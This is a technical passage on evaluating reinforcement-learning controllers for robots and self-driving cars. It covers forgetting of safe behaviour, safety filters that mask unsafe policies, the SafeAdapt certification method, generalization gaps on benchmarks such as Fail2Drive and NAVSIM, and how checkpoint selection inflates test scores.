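The second jump is stronger evidence of forgetting. By then CPO had trained on the button task for 2 million timesteps, and then on the drawer and the tap for another 4 million. The button task hadn't changed, so unfamiliar dynamics can't explain the new violations. If the policy had learned to spare the mug by the end of its first round of training on the button task, later training had damaged that ability. CPO's success rate was also 24 percentage points lower when it returned to the task, while PPO's fell by only 1 point.

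CPO was already training again when Coursey and colleagues recorded these costs, so the violations may have come from the policy as it stood before this training or from its first updates under the new reward. Testers could find out which by switching training off and comparing checkpoints from the end of the first visit to the button task with checkpoints from just before the second.

CPO's design makes such forgetting likely. It applies the cost limit only during policy updates, which use data from recent episodes. It does nothing to protect safe behaviour in tasks missing from those episodes. When a task returns, CPO can correct violations only after they appear in the data.

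Safe EWC showed no such jump, but its total cost on the button task was 42,172, against 8,388 for CPO and 4,296 for plain PPO, which ignores cost. The results varied widely between seeds. One possible explanation is that PPO soon learned a direct movement that happened to miss the mug, while Safe EWC kept making unsuccessful attempts. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing immediately after updates because the final policy's average can hide temporary failures. The button results show that testers also need the total cost, since a controller can avoid an initial jump and still accumulate a high cost over its whole time on the task.

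### Filters that hide unsafe policies

A filter that overrides a robot's unsafe actions is also called a shield. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) warn in *SAFEADAPT* that shields may mask the forgetting of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. After its forklift training, the delivery vehicle's policy might steer straight at an obstacle it used to avoid. If the shield corrects the wheel speeds in time, a retention test will record no collision.

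Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, show how heavily controllers trained with a safety filter can depend on it to avoid collisions. They trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using SAC and a filter that prevented collisions while changing the robots' actions as little as possible. When they removed the filter, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision.

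They give two reasons. The filter turns many different proposals into the same safe movement, so dangerous proposals lead to good results and the learner overrates them. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one. These robots never learned to avoid each other, but with the filter on, their collision record would look the same as that of robots that had learned and then forgotten.

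In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) also found that a policy trained behind a filter did well with the filter but much worse without it. To fix this, they kept the filter during training and added a reward for proposing actions that need no correction. This worked in their navigation tests and on a humanoid robot. However, in Gadipudi and colleagues' tests with three robots with momentum, policies trained this way still collided in 23% to 67% of episodes.

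Gadipudi and colleagues instead generated artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to copy the filter's response to each. Policies that sensed only their immediate surroundings then completed 1,800 episodes with no filter and no collisions. The improvement came from adding situations that filtered training had left out.

Developers should therefore test the old and new checkpoints with and without the filter. They can do the unfiltered tests in simulation, where a collision harms nobody. If only the new checkpoint collides without the filter, the update damaged the policy's own ability to avoid collisions. If both collide, the policy has probably always relied on the filter to avoid them.

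Tests with the filter on are still necessary because the policy will operate with it. But a filter can't keep every policy safe. Gadipudi and colleagues note that a robot with momentum can coast towards an obstacle and reach a point where none of its available accelerations satisfies the filter's safety conditions.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to log both the action a policy proposes and the one the robot carries out, since frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. A rise in corrections after an update is a useful warning, but it can't replace the unfiltered test because the filter keeps the policy away from the situations where it might do worst.

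### A guarantee before the update

A retention test can detect a loss of safety only after the update that caused it, and only if it includes situations where the policy has become unsafe. SafeAdapt, a method from Anisimov and colleagues, restricts the update in advance so that it can't make the policy unsafe on the old task. They tested it in grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where a player moves up, down, left or right to reach a goal while avoiding holes in the ice.

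SafeAdapt begins with a safe or unsafe label for every action in every position. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight into a hole. Engineers can write this as a general rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", without fully knowing how the environment works. The method then lists every position with at least one unsafe action, called a critical position, along with its safe actions.

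Next, SafeAdapt looks for a range around each of the trained policy's weights within which the policy is sure to stay safe. The policy gives each action a probability, and in operation the player takes the most probable one. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any critical position. SafeAdapt requires the safe actions in every critical position to have a combined probability above M/(1+M).

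With three safe actions and one unsafe action, this threshold is 75%. If the combined probability of the safe actions exceeds 75%, at least one of them must be above 25% and the unsafe action must be below 25%, so the most probable action is safe. The test is conservative, because a safe action can still be the most probable in a policy that misses the threshold.

The condition has to hold for each of the infinitely many combinations of weights in the region, so SafeAdapt passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. This gives a lower bound on the combined probability of the safe actions. SafeAdapt makes the region as large as it can while keeping this bound above the threshold. The bound becomes looser in deeper networks, so the certified region may be much smaller than the region that is actually safe.

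Finally, SafeAdapt trains the policy on the new task with PPO. After each update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge, a step called projection. A strong enough reward can override the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, but projection keeps every weight within its range regardless of the reward.

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and elastic weight consolidation, using ten seeds. On a four-by-four Frozen Lake, all three solved the new map every time. Their behaviour on the old map differed:

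| Method | Critical positions with a safe choice | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

After unrestricted training, the policy acted safely in most critical positions, but nearly all its episodes ended in a hole. A single bad choice at a position on its usual route is enough to cause this.

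The opposite happened in Poisoned Apple, a grid world in which the player collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After unrestricted training or elastic weight consolidation, the policy made unsafe choices in an average of 7% of critical positions, yet every test episode on the old task was safe. Both policies would have passed a retention test that counted violations. Their unsafe choices would have appeared only if something had put the player in a position it didn't normally reach.

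SafeAdapt made no unsafe choices in Poisoned Apple, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. Its certificate covers safety on the old task but not performance. The certified region may not contain a policy that can do the old or the new task well. On Frozen Lake maps of up to eight by eight squares, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old map, though its performance on the new map fell modestly at the largest size.

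The certificate also doesn't guarantee safety on the new task, where the player may fall into any number of new holes while the policy learns. It applies only if the player always takes the most probable action, so it doesn't cover the random choices that PPO makes during training.

Applying SafeAdapt to a vehicle would be difficult. It has to list every critical situation, which is possible on a small grid but not with 48 continuous sensor readings and two continuous wheel speeds. It also requires at least one safe action in every critical situation, and a fast vehicle just short of a wall may have none. The safety labels also have to stay correct. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking old labels against current dynamics and sensing, because braking that was safe on a dry floor may not be safe on a wet one.

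For most learned controllers, developers still have to rely on tests run after the update. They can strengthen those tests by starting some episodes in dangerous positions that the policy rarely reaches by itself.

### Adapting a physical robot arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a policy can adapt on physical hardware without losing its general skill or its safety. The policy controlled two joints of an industrial robot arm and had to bring the tip of the arm to one of four targets and hold it there. Reward depended on the distance to the target. If a joint reached its rotation limit, the arm incurred a cost and the episode ended.

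Josifovski and colleagues first trained the policy on all four targets in a simulator that varied the sensor noise and the stiffness and damping of the joints. They then adapted it to one target at a time, with ten updates of ten episodes each and a cost limit one-tenth as high as before. After each target, they tested the policy on that target and on the other three. The tests on the other three measured retention, because the policy had been trained on all four in simulation. They reported reward and cost separately.

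They compared adaptation with and without the cost limit, and with and without elastic weight consolidation. The two versions without the cost limit gained some reward on the current target, but the arm sped up, overshot and hit its joint limits, even when elastic weight consolidation protected the old weights.

With the cost limit alone, the policy did well on the current target and worse on the others. When Josifovski and colleagues combined reward and cost over all four targets, only the version with both protections improved on the original policy, but it adapted more slowly after each change of target. Some of the safety also came from doing the task less well, because the arm slowed down near a target or avoided approaching it when a joint was close to its limit.

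In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a small box without hitting the stand. After adaptation with both protections, its success rate rose from 20% to 60% on the physical robot and from 20% to 40% in a realistic simulation. The average cost fell to zero in both. The success rates come from five seeds and are all multiples of 20%, which would fit one grasp per seed. If so, the physical robot went from one success in five attempts to three. The policy adapted to one position of the box, and the results don't show separately how well it could still grasp the box elsewhere, so they are evidence more of adaptation than of retention.

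The method assumes that changes in the physical robot stay within the range of conditions the simulator covered, and it can't detect when they don't. If a joint wore beyond that range, the policy would keep adapting without warning that its original training no longer applied.

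## Transfer to environments and scenarios not used in training

How well a controller handles situations it first encounters in service depends on transfer, the effect of training in some environments or scenarios on performance in others. Transfer can improve performance, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Retention tests don't cover these new situations.

### Forward transfer and the generalization gap

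Suppose the delivery vehicle reaches its destination in 95% of episodes in the kind of yard it trained in. Its developers then try it in yards with moving forklifts, without training it there, and it succeeds in 60% of episodes. An untrained network, which drives more or less at random, succeeds in 5%. Developers can work out three measures from these figures:

- Zero-shot generalization is performance in new conditions without any training in them. Here it is 60%.
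- The generalization gap is performance in trained conditions minus performance in matching unseen conditions. Here it is 95 − 60 = 35 points.
- Forward transfer is the benefit of earlier training to a new task. Here it is 60 − 5 = 55 points.

For a sequence of T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate forward transfer from the performance matrix, averaging over every task except the first:

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(i−1,i) − b_i], for i = 2 to T

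R(i−1,i) is the score on task i just before the policy trains on it, and b_i is an untrained network's score on the same task.

The vehicle can have both high forward transfer and a large gap, because forward transfer compares two policies in the forklift yards, while the gap compares one policy in two kinds of yard. Developers need the forward transfer to decide whether to build on the old policy or start from scratch. To decide whether to let the vehicle work among forklifts as it is, they need the 60% itself and the cost in those yards.

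Researchers also measure forward transfer by learning speed. If the old policy needs 200 episodes among forklifts to reach 90% and a new network needs 800, the earlier training saved 600 episodes.

### How far a test lies from training

Test conditions can differ from training conditions in small or large ways. In rough order of distance, the main kinds of shift are:

1. New random seeds, which change only the starting conditions, as in the delivery vehicle's 1,000 trials.
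2. New parameter values, such as a heavier load, a narrower corridor or a different colour.
3. New scenario classes, such as a completely blocked road for a policy that has only met obstacles it could drive around.
4. New maps, with different road layouts.
5. Another simulator, which may change the physics, the sensors and the behaviour of other traffic all at once.
6. The physical world, where the sim-to-real gap comes in.

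Testers can vary a scenario parameter across a whole range to find where a controller's behaviour changes. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, did this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They placed two parked cars on either side of a road and narrowed the space between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing. A driving model called TFv6 usually did not enter spaces narrower than about 2.8 metres. Another, BridgeDrive, kept going at every width, even when the cars blocked the road completely.

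*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a 2026 study, tested policies in CARLA that had never trained on CARLA's maps. The policies sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn although there was room to finish it, probably because such turns were unfamiliar. They also handled stop signs badly, but probably because training never rewarded them for stopping there. If so, they never learned the skill and would lack it on any map.

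The list is only roughly ordered by difficulty, because difficulty depends on what the policy relies on. In the experiments below, a robot arm's success rate halved when one object changed colour, while driving models performed well in new scenario classes where they only had to keep driving normally.

### Separate levels for training and testing

Reinforcement-learning researchers used to test most policies in the environments used for training, so a policy could score well by memorising them. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained and tested policies on separate levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program builds each level from a random seed (procedural generation), so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep some for testing.

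"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" (Cobbe et al., 2019) describes policies trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of the video game CoinRun and tested on new levels without further training. With a fairly small network, policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels. A deeper network did better on new levels, and so did policies trained with some random actions.

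Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to 16 games and found that policies needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. They also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, always starting from the first. In most games the policies became competent at the first several levels, but presenting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

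The training and test levels in these studies came from the same generator, so they differed only in their random seeds. Even this small a difference can make a policy unsafe. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained policies on small grids containing a goal and one square of lava. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping onto the lava as a catastrophe. Although the policies had encountered lava many times in training, those that performed perfectly on their training grids still stepped onto it in grids with new layouts. Policies trained with a standard algorithm did so even after training on 1,000 grids.

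Kenton and colleagues reduced these catastrophes by averaging nine separately trained networks and by adding a classifier that blocked actions it classified as dangerous, but averaging made no significant difference in a simplified version of CoinRun. They suspect this is because the character is committed to the fall once it jumps, several steps before it lands in the lava. However, disagreement among the networks helped predict a fall shortly before it happened, so a controller could use it to decide when to ask for human help.

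### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a driving benchmark that extended held-out testing from new levels to new scenario classes. It has 100 pairs of short routes in a large CARLA town. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA material, and the other has the same location and traffic but adds one targeted shift. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the standard route and an animal crosses it on the shifted one.

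The shifts come from 17 new scenario classes in four groups:

- Distractions that the driver should ignore, such as a construction site beside the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
- Unfamiliar obstacles that the driver has to steer around.
- Unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop, such as animals, or a car that brakes without brake lights.
- Situations that call for behaviour rarely or never shown in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

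Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models and a rule-based expert, running each with three random seeds. A run succeeds if the car finishes the route in time without an infraction. The success rates were:

| Model | Familiar routes | Shifted routes | Gap in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | −24.0% |
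| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | −1.8% |

The seven learned models scored an average of 22.8% lower on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects, so poor vision can't explain its failures.

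Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four models that did well on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) to find out which shifts caused the drop in performance. They used the harmonic mean of the success rate (SR) and CARLA's driving score (DS), which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), is low if either score is low.

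This score fell by an average of 53.6% on routes that called for new behaviour and 33.6% on routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around. It fell by only 7.2% on routes with unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop, and by about 4% on routes with distractions. The models were therefore much better at carrying on as usual, or at braking for something new, than at doing something they hadn't practised.

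PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ had apparently learned to change lanes when they met certain familiar objects, rather than whenever something blocked their lane. When the testers removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign. Similarly, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, human-like legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

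### What the pairs show

Pairing each shifted route with a matching familiar one separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the route. TransFuser++ had a combined score of about 58 on familiar routes and 40.4 on the matching routes with unfamiliar obstacles. Because the road and the traffic are the same on both routes, the drop of about 18 points is the effect of the new obstacles, apart from random variation between runs. The other 42 or so points missing from a perfect score of 100 were already missing on the familiar routes.

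Repeated runs of the same scenario can produce very different scores. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed, and the driving score was 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others. A difference between a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence.

A low score on the shifted routes would mean little if the routes were impossible to complete. To drive them, the expert uses a program that reads the state of the simulated world directly, with rules that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to cover the new scenarios. Its success rate fell by only 1.8% in relative terms, and it would have fallen sharply if many of the new routes had been impossible. This shows that a driver with the expert's information can complete nearly all of them. A driver with a single camera may still be unable to, which matters most for scenarios designed to deceive a camera.

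An expert's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. In another of Bulat and colleagues' tests, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left enough room to pass. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20. Testers who relied on the expert would have wrongly discarded these scenarios as impossible. Bulat and colleagues instead compared the free space with the width of the car plus a safety margin.

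Some pairs isolate the cause of a failure more narrowly than others. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal changes what crosses the road but not how the driver must respond. But the routes with a completely blocked road, a wall across the road or pedestrians walking in the lane are paired with familiar routes that have no special situation. The model only has to follow an empty road on the familiar route, but has to wait or follow people on foot on the unfamiliar one. Much of the 53.6% loss may therefore reflect behaviour that the models never learned, rather than a failure to apply known behaviour to something that looks different.

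### Small gaps and misleading averages

Like a low forgetting score, a small gap may only mean that the policy performed poorly to begin with. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8% on the shifted routes, from 24.7 to 24.5 out of 100. This was the smallest change of any model, but both scores were low. Cobbe and colleagues also warned that some gaps in their 16 games were small only because the policies did poorly on both training and test levels.

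Relative changes can also mislead when scores are low. UniAD's combined score on unfamiliar obstacles rose by 84.2%, but only from about 7 to 13. TCP and HiP-AD had almost the same relative drop in success, 19.7% and 19.8%, although HiP-AD lost nearly twice as many percentage points. Testers should therefore report both scores along with the gap, and set a minimum for performance in the new conditions.

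The gap can also shrink because a policy gets worse in familiar conditions. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, ran SimLingo in simulation, had an expert take over after mistakes or shortly before a crash became unavoidable, and trained the model on the expert's corrections. On Fail2Drive, the gap between its driving scores on familiar and shifted routes fell from 10.9 points to 5.5. Better driving on the shifted routes accounted for 3.0 points of the drop, and worse driving on the familiar routes accounted for 2.4.

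The success rates are better evidence that the method worked. Success rose from 55% to 66% on the shifted routes and barely changed on the familiar ones. The model also learned to stop at completely blocked roads, which were not in its extra training. Its success rate was still 17.5% lower, in relative terms, on the shifted routes than on the familiar ones. In the results that *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports, a newer model, BevAD, has the same relative drop but higher scores, with 83.3% on familiar routes and 68.7% on shifted ones.

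An average over many scenario classes can hide a complete failure in one. In one Fail2Drive class, a large wall blocks the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. The car should stop and wait until the simulator removes the wall. All four strong models went from a combined score of about 100 on the matching routes to 0. TransFuser++ failed too, although it has a laser scanner that can detect a wall whatever is printed on it. Its combined score over all routes fell by only 16.5%. If a class makes up 5 of 100 routes, failing all 5 lowers the overall success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

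Testers can reveal such failures by reporting each class separately, but this leaves few runs per class. Fail2Drive has about six pairs per class, so three seeds give each model about 18 runs on the shifted routes. That is enough to detect a drop in success rate from 100% to 0%, but a single run changes the rate by more than 5 points, so small differences are weak evidence.

The driving score may also reward the wrong behaviour. When parked cars blocked the road in Bulat and colleagues' test, SimLingo hit them in all 12 runs and averaged a driving score of 52.2. The three drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. SimLingo gained more for getting further along the route than it lost for the collisions. A model could therefore narrow its generalization gap in driving score by driving more recklessly.

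Bulat and colleagues proposed a score called decision accuracy, which averages the share of passable gaps that a controller gets through cleanly and the share of blocked gaps where it stops. Even this score can mislead. They further trained all the weights of a warehouse robot's policy on two kinds of narrowed aisle, then tested it on those and on a held-out third kind, narrowed by stacks of cartons. Its average decision accuracy over all three rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

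The robot's improved skill at passing through gaps transferred to the held-out aisles, a kind it hadn't trained in. After the update, it got through passable gaps cleanly in all 35 attempts, up from 11. But the same update made it unsafe at blocked gaps in these aisles, where it had previously stopped in all 15 attempts and now made contact in all 15.

### A robot arm and a change of colour

In *Evaluating the Perception, Understanding, and Forgetting of Progressive Neural Networks*, Güitta-López, Boal and López-López (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a small red cube, using only a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. The trained policy succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes. To study transfer, they changed the colours of the cube, the robot or the background and tested the policy again, keeping the task, physics and camera position the same.

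Success fell to 78.8% with a white cube and to 49.7% with a blue one, a generalization gap of 50.3 points for the blue cube. Güitta-López and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to make little use of the image's blue channel, because neither the red cube nor the mostly orange robot contained any blue. The blue cube also contrasted poorly with the green floor and the robot's black shadow. These figures come from one trained policy, and another training run might depend on different colours.

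Next, they tested whether a progressive neural network could adapt to the new colours. This design keeps the trained network, called the teacher, with its weights fixed. It adds a smaller network, the student, which learns the new task while also receiving signals from inside the teacher. The student starts out with the teacher's policy, so at first it performs just as the teacher would. They trained one student for each of three colour changes and then tested it again with the original colours:

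| Change | Before student training | After student training | Training steps | Original colours, after student training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cube | 78.8% | 99.0% | 1.6 million | 83.7% |
| White floor and sky | 69.8% | 94.7% | 5.65 million | 80.9% |
| Blue cube | 49.7% | 85.6% | 10.65 million | 99.8% |

The teacher needed about 40 million steps to level off, so the students seem to have learned quickly. But this comparison doesn't measure forward transfer properly, because the teacher learned with the original colours and is a much larger network. A fair comparison would also require training a student-sized network from scratch on each new colour scheme. This control matters most for the blue cube, where the student's average reward levelled off well below the teacher's with the red one. If a network trained from scratch did better on blue, forward transfer would be negative, meaning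 that the teacher's influence had harmed the student's learning.

The last column shows that fixing the teacher's weights didn't prevent forgetting. The students that mastered their new colours lost 16 to 19 points with the original ones, probably because they came to rely more on their own weights than on the teacher's signals. The blue-cube student learned its new task least well and kept almost all of the old skill. In a simpler version of the network without a memory layer, the white-cube student could hardly do either task, scoring 32.7% with the white cube and 31.6% with the red one. Güitta-López and colleagues nevertheless describe this as almost no forgetting.

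## When a test scenario counts as held out

A generalization gap is only meaningful if the held-out test is independent of the training data, the developers' choices and the training objective. Leaving a scenario out of the training runs doesn't guarantee this. The policy may still have trained on the same stretch of road, or the developers may have tried dozens of checkpoints on the scenario and kept the one that did best. The test may also score the same thing that training rewarded, in which case it misses any fault the reward didn't penalize.

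### Training and testing on the same roads

NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark for driving planners, built from recorded drives in Singapore, Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. In its first version, NAVSIMv1, a planner sees one recorded moment and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. A planner usually scores 0 out of 100 for a scene if it causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, its score depends on safe distances, progress and comfort.

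No scene is in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets share most of their roads. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. This is a form of data leakage, because the training data gives the planner information about the test. The planner can memorise the layout of a junction in training and rely on that memory in the test.

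To measure the effect, Poh and colleagues divided the cities into districts and assigned each district to training, validation or test. This cut the overlap from 89.6% to 0.2%. They then trained four planners, once on the original split and once on the geographic one. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and a laser scanner, while Latent TransFuser and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only data about its own car's motion, so it can't recognise a place.

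### Comparing planners on common scenes

Testing each version of a planner on its own split's test set doesn't isolate the effect of overlap with training, because the two test sets differ in other ways too. For example, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the geographic test set and 33.5% of the original one. The Ego-MLP trained on the geographic split scored 2.3 points higher on its own test set than the version trained on the original split did on its own. Separating training and test locations can't help a planner that never recognises locations, so the gain must come from other differences between the splits.

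Poh and colleagues therefore picked out 7,941 scenes on which neither version had trained, and tested both versions on all of them. An easy scene is then equally easy for both, and the difficulty of the scenes cancels out of the difference in score. The table gives the change in score from the original split to the geographic one:

| Planner | Each version on its own test set | Both versions on the same scenes |
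|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | +2.3 | −1.5 |

The common scenes show a loss that the separate test sets had mostly hidden, but the training sets still differ. The geographic training set has about 50% more scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and 40% more from Boston. Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of such differences. Subtracting it leaves between 1.9 and 4.6 points attributable to memory of places.

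Poh and colleagues also checked this more directly by dividing the common scenes according to whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points at the 6,769 scenes where one had, and by 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, at the other 1,172. DrivoR's figures were 4.0 and 0.3. If the original training set simply produced better controllers, its advantage would have appeared in both groups of scenes.

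The original version of DiffusionDrive had an advantage of about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on. So training at the same place helped almost as much as training on the same scene.

DiffusionDrive's maps of its surroundings also suggest that it memorized places. The version trained on the original split predicted roads hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible ones, while the version trained on the geographic split did clearly worse on hidden roads. However, a model can memorize places without learning to draw maps. DrivoR has no mapping task and still lost 3.4 points, and DiffusionDrive's score dropped by about the same amount whether or not Poh and colleagues trained it with the task.

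Most of the few-point drop in average score came from scenes where the planner failed completely. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 5.4% of the common scenes after training on the original split and in 10.6% after training on the geographic one. Leaving the road was the largest cause.

### The dispute over memorised places

Three months earlier, in *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion, that memorised locations are unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model only on Pittsburgh scenes. Its score should have fallen if it had relied on memorising the city, but it rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They repeated the experiment on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA, by removing two towns. The driving score in those towns barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2.

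The Pittsburgh test used NAVSIMv2, which scores planners more strictly and adds a second stage in which the planner starts from positions off the recorded path and receives computer-generated views of the scene.

Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser and tested both on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv2, the two sensor-based planners lost 19.4 and 15.9 points in Pittsburgh.

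This reply doesn't settle the dispute, because Poh and colleagues didn't retrain DrivoR without Pittsburgh and left out the generated views. The choice of planner probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since DrivoR lost 9.1 points in their main experiment at the Pittsburgh scenes that an original training drive had passed. The generated views are a more likely explanation, because remembering the path earlier drivers took through a junction may help less when the car starts somewhere those drivers never went. Testing versions of DrivoR trained with and without Pittsburgh on each stage separately would show whether this is right.

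The CARLA result is weak evidence. DrivoR completed only 24.1% of the routes in the two towns even when it had trained there, so it had little skill to lose. Keeping whole towns out of training is an established practice in CARLA. For example, *LangProp* (2024) describes older benchmarks whose training routes leave out towns 2 and 5.

Even when test places are kept separate from training places, a planner could score well without showing that it can react to traffic. In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues cut off DrivoR's view of the current scene and gave it stored impressions from earlier drives at the same spot. The planner then had information about the road but couldn't see the traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with its cameras on. The car's starting speed and acceleration often reveal that the recorded driver was already braking, and together with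 the road layout this is nearly enough information to plan four seconds of driving. On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and drives a whole route, the same planner scored 34.7 without its cameras and 61.0 with them.

### How choosing checkpoints uses up a test

The best checkpoint's score is usually partly due to chance, so it overstates the checkpoint's success rate. If developers reuse the same scenarios after every update, this effect accumulates and the scenarios effectively become part of the training data.

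If every checkpoint has a true success rate of 80% and each is tested on 100 random episodes, the best score among twenty checkpoints will average about 87%. After ten updates with twenty checkpoints each, the best of the 200 scores will average about 90%. Retesting the best checkpoint on the same episodes won't reveal this overestimate, because a deterministic simulator will produce the same score.

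Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, measured how much checkpoint selection affects the scores of a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks. For most training methods, they tested about twenty checkpoints per run, each on 100 episodes. The best checkpoint beat the average of the last five by 5.5 to 13.6 points, depending on the method. Among the methods with three training runs, the choice between these two scores changed which method came first on one task, carrying a plate between racks.

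Luck doesn't explain the whole difference. Policies trained with DEAS closed a dishwasher in 97.0% of episodes at their best, but in only 27.2% by the end of training. They had lost a real ability, and a developer would be right to go back to an earlier checkpoint and test it on new episodes. Zhang and colleagues report the average of the last five checkpoints because they could set that rule before seeing any results.

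Developers can keep test scenarios held out by choosing checkpoints on separate validation scenarios. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of software agents, picks each method's checkpoint by its success on validation tasks and uses the benchmark only to report results. *RACE* (2026) proposes ranking robot checkpoints by how well they predict the actions in held-out demonstrations, which requires no test runs. But prediction error is an imperfect guide to success, because a robot can correct some deviations, while others cause it to fail the task.

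With public benchmarks, it's easy to use test scenarios for development. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) compared versions of its driving model on 44 of Bench2Drive's 220 test routes, and it also reported the model's success rate on all 220. If the comparisons influenced the design, a fifth of the test routes were used for validation.

New routes can show how much harm such reuse has done. Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive added a new set of 220 routes, and *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both sets. SimLingo (2025) has a driving score of 85.07 on the old routes and 86.55 on the new ones. If its developers had fitted it closely to the old routes, its score should have fallen. The driving score of Huang and colleagues' own model fell from 94.48 to 92.33, and its success rate fell by the equivalent of six routes, which could be chance. These results show little sign of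 inflation, but the two sets may differ in difficulty, as the two NAVSIM test sets did, and easier new routes would hide some inflation.

### Sealed tests and separate testers

A sealed test keeps its scenarios secret and returns only scores, so developers can't train on the scenarios or adjust the policy to individual failures. The public leaderboard for CARLA worked this way. *TransFuser* (2022) describes 100 secret routes and a limit of 200 hours of evaluation per team each month. The limit matters as much as the secrecy, because a team with unlimited submissions could still pick a version that scored well by chance.

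Keeping test routes secret also has drawbacks. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), the leaderboard gave a score of zero, without warning, on any route where the submitted software crashed. A team could easily mistake a programming error for bad driving. The leaderboard also had no official validation routes, and developers could hardly build matching ones without knowing what the secret routes were like. The same paper describes the 100 secret routes as 20 routes repeated with five random seeds, so they offered less variety than 100 different routes would.

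Developers who design their own tests may pick scenarios they expect the policy to handle, or relax a pass mark after seeing the results. A separate test team also guards against these risks. AMLAS-RL, the assurance method that Imrie and colleagues illustrate with the delivery vehicle, assigns verification to a separate team for this kind of reason. The team still needs a supply of new scenarios, because once it has described a failure to the developers and they have fixed it, the team can use that scenario to check the repair but no longer as a held-out test.

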